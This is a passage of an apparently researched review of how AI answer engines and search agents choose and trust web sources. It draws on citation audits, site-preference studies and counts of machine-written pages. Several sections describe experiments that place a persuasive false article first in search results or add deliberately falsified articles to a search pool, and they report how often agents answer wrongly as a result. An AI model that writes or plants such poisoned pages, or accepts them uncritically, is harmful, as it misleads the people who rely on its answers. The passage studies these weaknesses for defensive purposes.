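The one real conflict left is that Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link more to the top 1,000 sites than ordinary results do, while Grossman and colleagues found that they link less, in the same year. But the difference Grossman and colleagues found is small. The top 1,000 sites received 37.8% of the links in ordinary results and 36.5% of those in overviews. That 1.3-point gap could easily reverse with another popularity list, another set of countries, or an average over pages instead of links. The gap was much wider for the first source listed, which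 was a top 1,000 site in 52.7% of ordinary results and 40.0% of overviews.

Most likely, AI Overviews cite popular sites about as often as ordinary results do, while some chatbots, such as Gemini, cite them less. Researchers could settle this by calculating the shares for one set of results with both lists and both kinds of average.

### One engine or several

On the ten prompts that all four engines answered, Tannenbaum found that the engines together cited an average of 43 addresses per prompt. ChatGPT cited 43% of them, Google and Perplexity 24% each, and Copilot 11%. An agent that used only one engine would have missed most of the pages that the others cited.

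It might not have missed most of the facts, because many of those pages may repeat one another. None of these audits measured how many facts an extra engine adds, which would be more useful than knowing how many web addresses it adds.

An agent that queries several engines is more likely to find the one page with a correction or a local rule, and to detect conflicts between its sources. Using four suppliers with similar prices costs about four times as much as using one. The agent still needs to check that the pages are independent, because four engines can return copies of the same press release at different addresses. Two suppliers may also sell results from the same index.

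Asking the same engine again is an easier way to find more pages. Tannenbaum found that, on average, two-thirds of the combined list of addresses changed from one day to the next, though a change in how his company collected the data may have caused some of this. But an agent rechecking a fact may not find the page again by repeating its query, so it should keep the address and a copy of the relevant passage.

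The audits mostly describe finished answers, so they are less informative about agents that run their own searches. The comparison of Google with Bing is probably a better guide than the comparisons between chatbots to what happens when such an agent switches search providers.

### Citations, visits and influence

Citations bring sites very few visits. Huang and colleagues quote a Pew finding that people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. An overview in Xu and colleagues' data had about eight citations. If the clicks were evenly spread, a site cited in 1,000 overviews would get one or two visits. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies about three. Citing a wide range of sites helps readers check an answer, but it therefore does little for the sites' income.

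An answer engine can cite a page but use almost nothing from it. Huang and colleagues compared the text of AI answers with that of the pages they cited. Wikipedia and longer pages contributed more than their share, while social media and discussion forums contributed less, by up to 22 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to check each one against the cited pages. They found that 7.0% did not appear in any of the text they had collected, and another 4.1% conflicted with it. Some of the missing claims may have come from pages the researchers could not read in full, or from social media, which they left out. Others presumably came from the training data of the model that wrote the overviews, or from pages the overviews did not cite.

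Audits of citations also miss pages that AI models open but do not cite. Tannenbaum describes research by Strauss and colleagues on about 14,000 conversations in which models did this. A grower's advice could decide an answer without leaving a trace that an auditor could find. To learn whether a page mattered, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the answer changes.

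## Controlled tests of how search results steer agents

Several research teams have changed the results a search tool gives an agent and recorded how the agent's answers changed. Most of these experiments use invented facts and small document collections, so the effects could be larger or smaller on the live web.

### One false article in first place

Shah and Ozgur used their invented web to test how a false top search result affects agents' answers. They had GPT-5 write four separate worlds, each with its own laws, companies and court cases, and removed any question that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. Each agent then answered the remaining 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of its first results page. The true articles stayed in the index, and the agent could search without limit.

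One question asks for the maximum fine for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets under a fictional 2026 law. The correct answer, $2.5 million, appears in at least four articles on different sites. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented study, and calls $2.5 million a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

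| Who answered | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

One false article cost GPT-5 72% of its correct answers. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents did not search much more when their sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. More searching didn't always help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline and still got the order of events wrong. A general warning was not enough, since every agent's prompt already included instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

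The human scores show that the questions were answerable with the same search tool. They are less precise than they look, because all 50 questions came from one world. (Exactly 50 answers, each marked right or wrong, can't produce a score of 93%, so the scoring is also a little unclear.)

All six models came from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment also added a persuasive false article and put it first. Shah and Ozgur didn't test the same article in fifth or tenth place, so they can't say how much of the harm came from its rank.

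The way a false claim reaches a model may also affect whether the model accepts it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models the same false claim from different sources. The models followed it more often when the source seemed more reliable, and especially when it appeared as the official output of a lookup tool. Agents also receive web pages through a tool, so they might trust a false page somewhat more for that reason, although a list of search results is less official than the output in that test.

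### Swapping the first two results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated the effect of result order from the effect of adding a false page. They tested ten newer models on 200 small collections of invented documents. One collection, about who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, has 20 documents. Three name Ines Ashdown (the right answer), two name Maren Morrow, and the rest are irrelevant. The first results page always shows one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu ran each question twice, once with the wrong document first and once with the right one first.

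Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable result. For comparison, Xiao and Yu also put all five relevant documents into the prompt in full, with no searching, and again varied which came first.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers when searching (points) | Increase with all the evidence supplied (points) | Searches that ended with no choice |
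|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

GLM-5 has the smallest effect (first column) partly because it usually chose neither of the two names (last column), so few of its answers could be wrong.

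Declining was often reasonable, because each agent had only three tool calls. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had used all three, and had seen one document for each name. Little in the documents showed which to believe. Ashdown is the right answer in the full collection, where three documents name her and two name Morrow, but an agent could discover that only by searching again instead of opening one of the documents. An agent with all five documents in its prompt could count them. The order effect may therefore have vanished because the agents could see all the evidence, rather than because they no longer searched. Xiao and Yu acknowledge this difference between the two versions.

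The documents are also very short, with a median of 17 or 18 words, and the nine-word snippets often contain part of the answer. Real pages have dates, authors and arguments that could help an agent decide. The size of the effect also depends on the test's rules. In earlier versions with different rules for the tool calls and the first results page, the effect for Opus 5 ranged from 7 to 36 points. The estimate was positive for every model in every version, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

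An agent allowed more than three tool calls could correct more of these mistakes, though the agents in Shah and Ozgur's experiment used few of the 100 rounds of searching and reading they were allowed.

### Unopened pages and unheeded ones

An agent can go wrong because it never opens the page that would correct it, or because it reads the page and keeps the wrong answer anyway. Xiao and Yu recorded which documents each agent opened, and Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 show the difference clearly. These are the results from the 200 trials in which the wrong document came first:

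| Model | Opened the right document | Wrong after opening it | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 trials | 0% | 43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 trials | 66% | 100% |

Opus 5 usually did not open the right document, and it made mistakes only in those cases. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened the right document but still usually gave the wrong answer. Reading more pages might therefore help Opus 5 a lot and MiniMax M2.5 much less.

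This comparison wasn't randomized, because each agent chose which documents to open. Opus 5 may have opened the second document mainly when it was already less likely to rely on the first. The scoring also counted some answers as wrong choices just because they were incorrect and mentioned the wrong name. Removing the cases the researchers identified lowers Opus 5's figure from 43% to 37%.

Fruitless early searches can also keep an agent on the wrong line of search. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier searches that were either fruitless or neutral. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to change direction after the fruitless searches. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 87% of trials after the neutral record and 23.5% after the fruitless one. For the other seven, the rate fell by about 4 to 17 percentage points. When the researchers described the same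 earlier work as somebody else's, they found no clear difference.

### Telling agents to read both sides

In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu tested two instructions for making agents check their answers. The user in this experiment suggests a wrong answer and asks the agent to check it, so the results don't show whether the instructions would also reduce the effect of order. Each agent had eight tool calls. Three documents supported each answer, but those for the right answer were first-hand records from the time, while the others were written later. Counting documents would not settle the question, so the agent had to judge the quality of the evidence.

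The "read both sides" instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The other instruction was to search for evidence against the agent's leading answer. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Added effect of "read both sides" | Added effect of seeking contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +16.5 | +30.0 |
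| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +21.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +1.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −12.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +11.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Telling the models to search for contrary evidence helped four of the six a great deal, and Luna's searches suggest why. After the user suggested a name, Luna included it in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and the keyword search returned more pages that supported that name. An agent that has seen only one candidate can follow the "read both sides" instruction without looking for another, which may be why the instruction to search for contrary evidence worked better.

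MiniMax M2.5 did worse with either instruction, even though it opened the correcting documents at least as often. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more of them, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. A developer would need to test an instruction on the specific model and check both its answers and how many pages it opens.

A developer can also enforce a rule in the software that runs the agent, for example by rejecting any answer until the agent has opened pages on two different sites. Shah and Ozgur suggest enforcing such checks but did not test them. Such a rule would probably work better against Opus 5's mistakes than against MiniMax M2.5's.

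### Preferences for particular sites

Agents also favour some sites over others when the results are equally suitable. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests to search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, such as two hotels in the right area and within budget. It showed the models each list several times in rotated order, so every result appeared in every position.

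Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and these were largely the same sites across models. Familiarity can't fully explain these preferences. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, but half avoided Expedia, which is also very well known. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

These preferences could outweigh the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse result 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

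A model that seems to prefer a site might instead prefer the way its pages are written. To test this, the researchers took pairs of equally suitable results, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped their web addresses without changing the titles or text. Every model chose the result with the preferred site's address more often, whether it was choosing products, papers or hotels. When choosing products, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the result with the preferred address about 64% of the time and the one with the avoided address about 36%, a difference of 27 points. Across the models, the difference was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels. A few of the smallest differences for hotels could be due to chance.

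Some of this may be sensible, because two shops can offer the same product at the same price but differ in how reliably they deliver it or give refunds. The researchers' list of requirements would not include that reliability. The study also provides little evidence about small sites, because Song and colleagues grouped together all the sites that appeared too rarely to rate separately. An orchid grower's shop would almost certainly be in that group.

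The researchers tested several remedies:

- **Hiding names and addresses** narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sites by about 12 points. Most of that came from hiding the address alone.
- **Supplying missing information** helped when a page did not give a price. Agents tended to assume that a preferred shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both results reduced the choice of the preferred shop by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model.
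- **Correcting the assumption in the prompt** had mixed results. Telling agents that a web address has nothing to do with price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the avoided shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false.
- **Balancing the training data** removed a mild preference for Amazon in three small models. Before training, they chose Amazon over another shop 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

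Such preferences may arise from patterns in training data. In the training experiment, Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained the same three models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when its product was no better. If big sites' pages are better on average, a model could learn a similar preference from real data, which would then count against an excellent page on an unfamiliar site.

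A nursery can supply missing information itself by putting its prices where they will appear in a snippet. Only the search supplier or the agent's developer can hide names, and doing so suits shopping better than research. For a question about residence permits, for example, one of the best reasons to believe a page is that it belongs to the immigration office.

Agents' preferences could also grow if search companies rank pages by what earlier agents chose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback with songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Hundreds of agents took turns to pick four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics, and decide which to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices shifted away from those of agents that judged independently. Sorting the list by number of recommendations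 increased that shift in 12 of the 13 models. The effect on web search may be weaker, because agents looking for facts have better reasons to disagree with earlier agents than those choosing songs.

### The same agent with a different search tool

Other experiments keep the agent the same and change the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for 830 hard questions. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with a tool that matches meaning, using slightly fewer searches. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%.

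GPT-4.1 improved from 14.6% to 35.4% with the better tool, and to 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the right pages rather than from misunderstanding them. These models are from 2025, but a newer one shows the same pattern. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 423 questions with a collection of 553 million documents. The results imply that it answered 92% correctly with search and 79% from memory alone. When given the supporting documents, it correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed with search. The researchers ran each test only once, so it might have answered a few of those correctly on a second attempt without the documents.

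An agent can score well without finding all the relevant facts. On the hardest set of questions in *CMASS*, GPT-6.1 Sol got 85% of the answers right but found evidence for only about three-quarters of the underlying facts. It presumably filled some of the gaps from memory, since it could answer 52.5% of those questions without searching, but memory would not help with recent changes such as a nursery's new opening hours.

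*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that the best ranking method depended on the collection and on how the agent read the documents. Automatically giving the agent the full text of every result made its prompt longer without a comparable gain in accuracy. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, supplying all the evidence in full nearly eliminated the effect of order, but there were only five very short documents, and doing the same with fifty long web pages would be much less practical.

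Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, made the comparison on the live web. They gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions, chosen to have conflicting or unhelpful search results, and connected it in turn to Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. The three suppliers look interchangeable by that measure, but the agent succeeded on different questions with each:

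| Correct with | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three suppliers | 10 |
| Two suppliers | 12 |
| One supplier | 22 |
| None | 56 |

The agent answered 44 questions correctly with at least one supplier. This fits the audits, which found that search engines return very different pages. But an agent choosing among the answers from all three suppliers would get 44 only if it picked a correct answer whenever there was one. Selvam and Ghosh also didn't run the agent three times with the same supplier. It might have answered some questions correctly on a second or third attempt, so the gain from using different suppliers is probably smaller than the difference between 26 and 44.

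With each supplier, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text for more than 50 of the questions that the agent got wrong. For example, one question asked how many seasons Blake Shelton had won in a given period, and the correct answer was five. One snippet listed the five seasons, but others nearby gave his overall total of nine, and the agent answered nine. A simple search for the answer's text can overstate how often this happens, because a "5" on a page may refer to something else.

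The two kinds of failure need different solutions. GPT-4.1 mostly needed better search, as its score with all the documents shows. The agent in Selvam and Ghosh's test often needed to choose better among conflicting statements, which a longer list of results could have made harder.

### Choosing results for variety

A search tool could also help by showing an agent different kinds of pages instead of near-copies. Shah and Ozgur suggest ranking results for diversity but did not test it. A standard way to do this is maximal marginal relevance, which picks results one at a time. At each step, it picks the page d with the highest

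score(d) = λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × similarity(d, the most similar page already picked)

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the search company chooses. At λ = 1, the method ranks pages by relevance alone. Lower values penalise a page more heavily for resembling one that is already on the list.

Suppose three pages give advice on repotting orchids. Page A, on a large gardening site, has a relevance of 0.90. Page B is a reworded version of A, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Page C, by the orchid grower, has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity to A of 0.30. The method picks A first, because nothing is on the list yet. With λ = 0.5, the scores for second place are

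B: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.05

C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

so the grower's page comes second instead of third. An agent that opens two pages now reads two accounts of the subject instead of the same one twice. The grower's page comes second for any λ below about 0.81.

The method would not have removed the false article in Shah and Ozgur's test from first place, because the similarity penalty starts with the second result. It could even make the problem worse by pushing the correct article down the list. Two articles about the same fictional law can be almost identical except for the fine, which is $2.5 million in one and $8.7 million in the other, so a similarity score might treat the correct article as a near-copy of the false one. The method would also tend to separate four true articles whose agreement is the best evidence an agent has.

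Limiting the number of results from each owner might work better, because it would keep independent pages that agree. It would not remove copies of the same press release published by different owners. None of these experiments tested either method against a false first result.

### When fewer pages can correct a mistake

In the example of the $2.5 million fine, four true articles outnumber one false one. If three of the four sites closed, an agent would find one article on each side and could no longer settle the question by counting. It would also be less likely to read a correction at all. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of opening any particular correcting page, whether or not it opens the others. With n such pages, its chance of opening at least one is

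1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 76% for four pages, 51% for two and 30% for one. The actual drop could be smaller, because the last correcting page might move up the results when the others disappeared, and agents would then be more likely to open it.

After an agent opens the right page, it still has to correct its answer. An agent like Opus 5 might need only one good correction. An agent like MiniMax M2.5, which often keeps a wrong answer after reading the right document, might need several pages that agree, and even those might not change its answer.

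Copies of the surviving page would not replace the lost pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several messages can agree because they come from the same document or tool, so the number that agree does not measure the strength of the evidence. It found that models strongly discounted exact repetitions. Reworded copies are harder to recognise, and machine-written pages could supply many of them.

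These experiments don't directly measure what happens when independent pages disappear. Shah and Ozgur added a false article but left all the true ones in place. Xiao and Yu varied the number of incorrect documents from one to three but always kept three correct ones. The tests of search tools changed how easily an agent could find pages but not which pages existed.

A direct test would keep the agent, the question and the false first result the same, and reduce the number of independent true pages from eight to four, two and one. In one version, irrelevant pages would replace the missing ones to keep the collection the same size. In a second version, reworded copies of one remaining true page would replace them. If accuracy fell in the first version but not in the second, that would mean agents count pages without checking where they came from, and copies of a false page could mislead them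 just as easily. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) makes a similar comparison without any searching, using some prompts in which two sources agree against a government record and others in which a claim is only repeated.

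## Machine-written pages in search results

When an independent site closes or goes out of date, other pages take its place in search results. A growing number of pages are machine-written, with most of the text generated by an AI model. Researchers have counted these pages in ordinary search results and among the sources that AI systems cite, and two teams have simulated how AI answers change as such pages become more common.

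### Among the pages that answer engines cite

For the audit *Synthetic Sources?*, published in May 2026, researchers at Northwestern University asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, all taken from real users of AI systems. A program entered the questions on the engines' public websites and saved every source in the answers. This produced 26,266 page addresses, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them. Many of the others led to PDFs, videos, images or pages that no longer worked.

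Pangram, a commercial detector, then rated how likely each page was to be AI-generated. The researchers counted the pages rated "highly likely" or "likely" as machine-written, which came to 3,056 pages, or 16%. They left out the "possibly AI" pages (1.4%) because that label could mean either mixed authorship or an uncertain result.

| Engine | Machine-written pages cited | Share of the engine's cited pages |
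|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% |

These shares are approximate. ChatGPT's 765 pages are 7.3% of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they had been able to read an average proportion of its pages, its share would be about 10%.

Copilot also spread its citations more evenly across sites than the other three did. An engine that cites more little-visited sites may find the orchid grower's, but it seems to find more machine-written pages too.

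The audit lists the 35 sites with the most machine-written citations. On 22 of them, every cited page that the researchers could read was machine-written. Five of the 22 are sections of one site, Sustainability Directory, and have 99 cited pages between them. An agent that counted web addresses could mistake them for five sources. Another of the 22, Factually, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so an engine that cites it is relying on another AI system's answer. Pangram flagged only 15 of the 1,180 cited Wikipedia pages.

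Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022, or on 200 that the researchers generated for the test. It did worse on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, missing 33 (31.4%). People may have written some of those articles, in which case it missed fewer. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among the cited pages, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated, not 16%.

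Druck and Smith, of the marketing company Graphite, found a much higher share for ChatGPT. In June 2026, 42.7% of the pages it cited were AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. But they used a different detector and included pages it labelled as mixed. Most of their questions also asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, which attract many marketing pages. On their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

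### In ordinary search results

The best measure for ordinary search comes from He and Govindan (2026), academics who do not sell a detector. In *DeGenTWeb*, they turned the titles of 10,000 wikiHow guides into Bing searches between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. They examined 15 pages from every site that had enough English prose. Judging a whole site is more reliable than judging one page, because a detector's occasional mistakes matter less. In tests, their method wrongly flagged about one human-written site in 800.

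Of the 18,169 sites that could be classified, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches. These sites appeared in an average of 6.1 results each, so together they made up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or an average of 1.5 per list of 20.

Bing did not clearly demote machine-written sites. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. The figures for their prevalence are lower bounds, because the detection method fails on text from the newest models. It missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with a commercial AI website builder in September 2026.

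Some of these sites had taken over the domain names of older sites. Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing results had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. About a third of those had been unused or inactive before ChatGPT's release. The web address of a defunct nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, now carries blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. If the orchid grower let the site's domain name lapse, an agent might later find somebody else's machine-written advice at the same address, whose long history would make the advice look trustworthy.

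Estimates for the web as a whole vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at 24% in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages alone is 33%, more than three times Pew's. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues added another for English, corrected for both detectors' errors and excluded very short pages. Those differences may explain the gap, though nobody has shown that they do.

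### From the pool to the top ten

The share of machine-written pages in a search tool's results can be larger or smaller than the share in the pool it searches. Yu, Kim and Kim, researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, simulated this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026). They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then had a small model, GPT-5 nano, act as a search-marketing specialist and write 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the original pages and using their most distinctive keywords.

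The researchers added these articles to the pool one at a time. After 20 rounds, each question had ten original pages and 20 machine-written ones, so 67% of the pages were machine-written. A search tool picked the top ten pages, and a model used them to answer the question. One version of the tool ranked pages with BM25, which matches words, and the other used a language model.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten (BM25 / language model) | Share of citations (BM25 / language model) | Correct answers (BM25 / language model) |
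|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

The second row understates the preference for machine-written pages, because the pool at that stage had only five of them per question and they could fill at most half of the top ten. On average, more than four of the five reached the top ten, compared with fewer than six of the ten original pages.

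Accuracy hardly changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the variety of sources collapsed, but they infer this from the share of machine-written pages and did not measure variety separately. Two of the ten retrieved pages were still originals at the end.

The result also depends on how the articles were written and which model wrote them. They used keywords from the pages they competed with, and in the language-model version, the same model wrote and ranked them. Bing's results from 2025 showed no comparable preference for machine-written sites. Real search engines also consider factors this simulation leaves out, such as links from other sites.

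In a second test, the added articles were harmful. A model wrote them without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. These articles made up a much smaller share of the search results than of the pool. When 67% of the pool was harmful, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten results and less than 0.1% of the language model's. When half the pool was harmful, their share of BM25's top ten was higher, at 24%.

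The answering model almost never cited the harmful pages that BM25 let through (at most 0.5% of citations). Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the harmful pages. The drop is weak evidence for that explanation, because accuracy with the language-model ranking also varied between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no harmful pages reached the answering model. Shah and Ozgur's agents did much worse with a single false article, but that article was always first in the list and was written to persuade.

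Ranking with a language model was clearly better at keeping out harmful pages but no better at keeping out accurate rewrites, and it costs more to run.

### Models that read their own articles

Yu and colleagues wrote all the new articles from real web pages. In Druck and Smith's *RAG Collapse*, each new article came instead from the model's own previous answer. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up pages and answers from them.

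The simulation started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In the version that replaced one page at a time, each round had four steps:

1. The model answered the question ten times from the current set of pages, which had at most ten.
2. The researchers picked one of the answers at random.
3. The model expanded that answer into an online article without changing its content.
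4. The article replaced one of the original pages, and the next round began.

After ten rounds no original page was left, and the simulation continued to round 20. A harsher version replaced every page in every round. The most realistic version added the new articles to a pool without replacing any pages, and a search tool chose passages from that pool.

Druck and Smith measured collapse by how similar the ten answers in a round were. For comparison questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same people or products. For other questions, a model compared ten pairs of answers, and the answers counted as collapsed if all ten pairs were paraphrases. The researchers excluded factual questions because those should get the same answer every time.

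These are the percentages of questions with collapsed answers when the model's articles replaced one page per round:

| Model | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | Other questions, start | Other questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |

Gemini's answers seem to have collapsed a little less often, but each percentage is based on 45 to 101 questions, and most of the margins of error overlap. In the largest test of the search version, GPT-5.2's answers collapsed for 74% of 742 comparison questions and 83% of 102 other questions. Without the added articles, the answers did not collapse.

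The surviving answer was partly due to chance. Before any replacement, some streamers appeared in all ten answers and others in only a few. After five rounds, with no new evidence about who was best, every streamer appeared in either all ten or none. But when the researchers ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

A single article could have a large effect, because models cited their own articles more often than other pages. In the second round, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 39% of its own articles, compared with 9% of the AI-generated pages already in the set and 7% of the human-written ones. Its own articles answered the question more directly, but a gap of 26 percentage points remained after adjusting for eight measures of quality. The model may have recognised its own style, or the articles may simply have matched its reasoning.

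Nearly 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions were AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. The simulation therefore shows the danger of a model reading its own answers, but provides little evidence about machine-written pages in general.

### Five pages with one origin

Accuracy can hold steady while independence falls. Suppose an agent wants to know whether to repot an orchid in flower and finds five pages. Each page is right 80% of the time, and their authors worked independently. If the agent follows the majority, its chance of being right is

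10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

Now suppose the five pages are rewrites of one good page, which is right 95% of the time. The agent is then also right 95% of the time, so an accuracy test would show a slight improvement.

Five independent pages that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong together on about one question in 3,000 (0.2⁵). So when most of them are wrong, at least one nearly always disagrees, which gives the agent a reason to look further. With five rewrites of the same page, the agent is wrong on one question in 20, and all five pages agree whenever it is wrong. The rewrites may also keep the old advice after the original author corrects it.

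Something similar probably happened in the simulation by Yu and colleagues. The machine-written articles were right more often than the pages they drew on (67% against 52%), presumably because each combined several originals. Accuracy therefore did not fall, even though most of the retrieved pages contained no evidence of their own.

To count independent sources, an agent would have to trace each page back to the origin of its evidence, such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this origin the "evidence root". The five rewrites share one root, however many websites they appear on.

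Without help, models are not good at telling copied reports from independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports were worded differently. These models are small or date from 2025, so others may do better, as most of the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* did when the repetition was exact.

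Telling a model where the reports came from helped in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when told that the three identical copies were reprints of one story. When given a similar note about the reworded reports, it still accepted 36%, and phi4 accepted 99%.

An agent's developer would also need a way to find the copies. A standard duplicate detector matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three AI models had reworded. Metales and colleagues had more success by checking whether the later report contained any new names. This check separated AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but identified only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source.

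However, copying is much older than AI. Metales and colleagues found that almost one in five of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, mainly because newspapers run the same agency stories or have the same owner. AI makes it easy to reword the copies, which hides where they came from.

### Model collapse

People often confuse these problems with model collapse, in which AI models get worse as companies train each new generation on text from earlier ones. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a die. If ten rolls happen to include no 2s, and somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Similarly, a model trained on another model's output can lose rare facts and phrases that the first model happened not to produce.

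Model collapse changes the model and requires at least one new round of training. The models that failed in the simulations had not been retrained, and better search results would have fixed their failures immediately.

The remedies differ too. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), adding machine-written text to real data does less harm than replacing the real data with it. *Context Collapse* (2026) also concludes that carefully accumulating data can prevent the worst outcomes. An AI company can therefore protect its training by keeping text from before 2022, but that archive won't help an agent find a nursery's current opening hours.

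### Accuracy, small publishers and the pace of change

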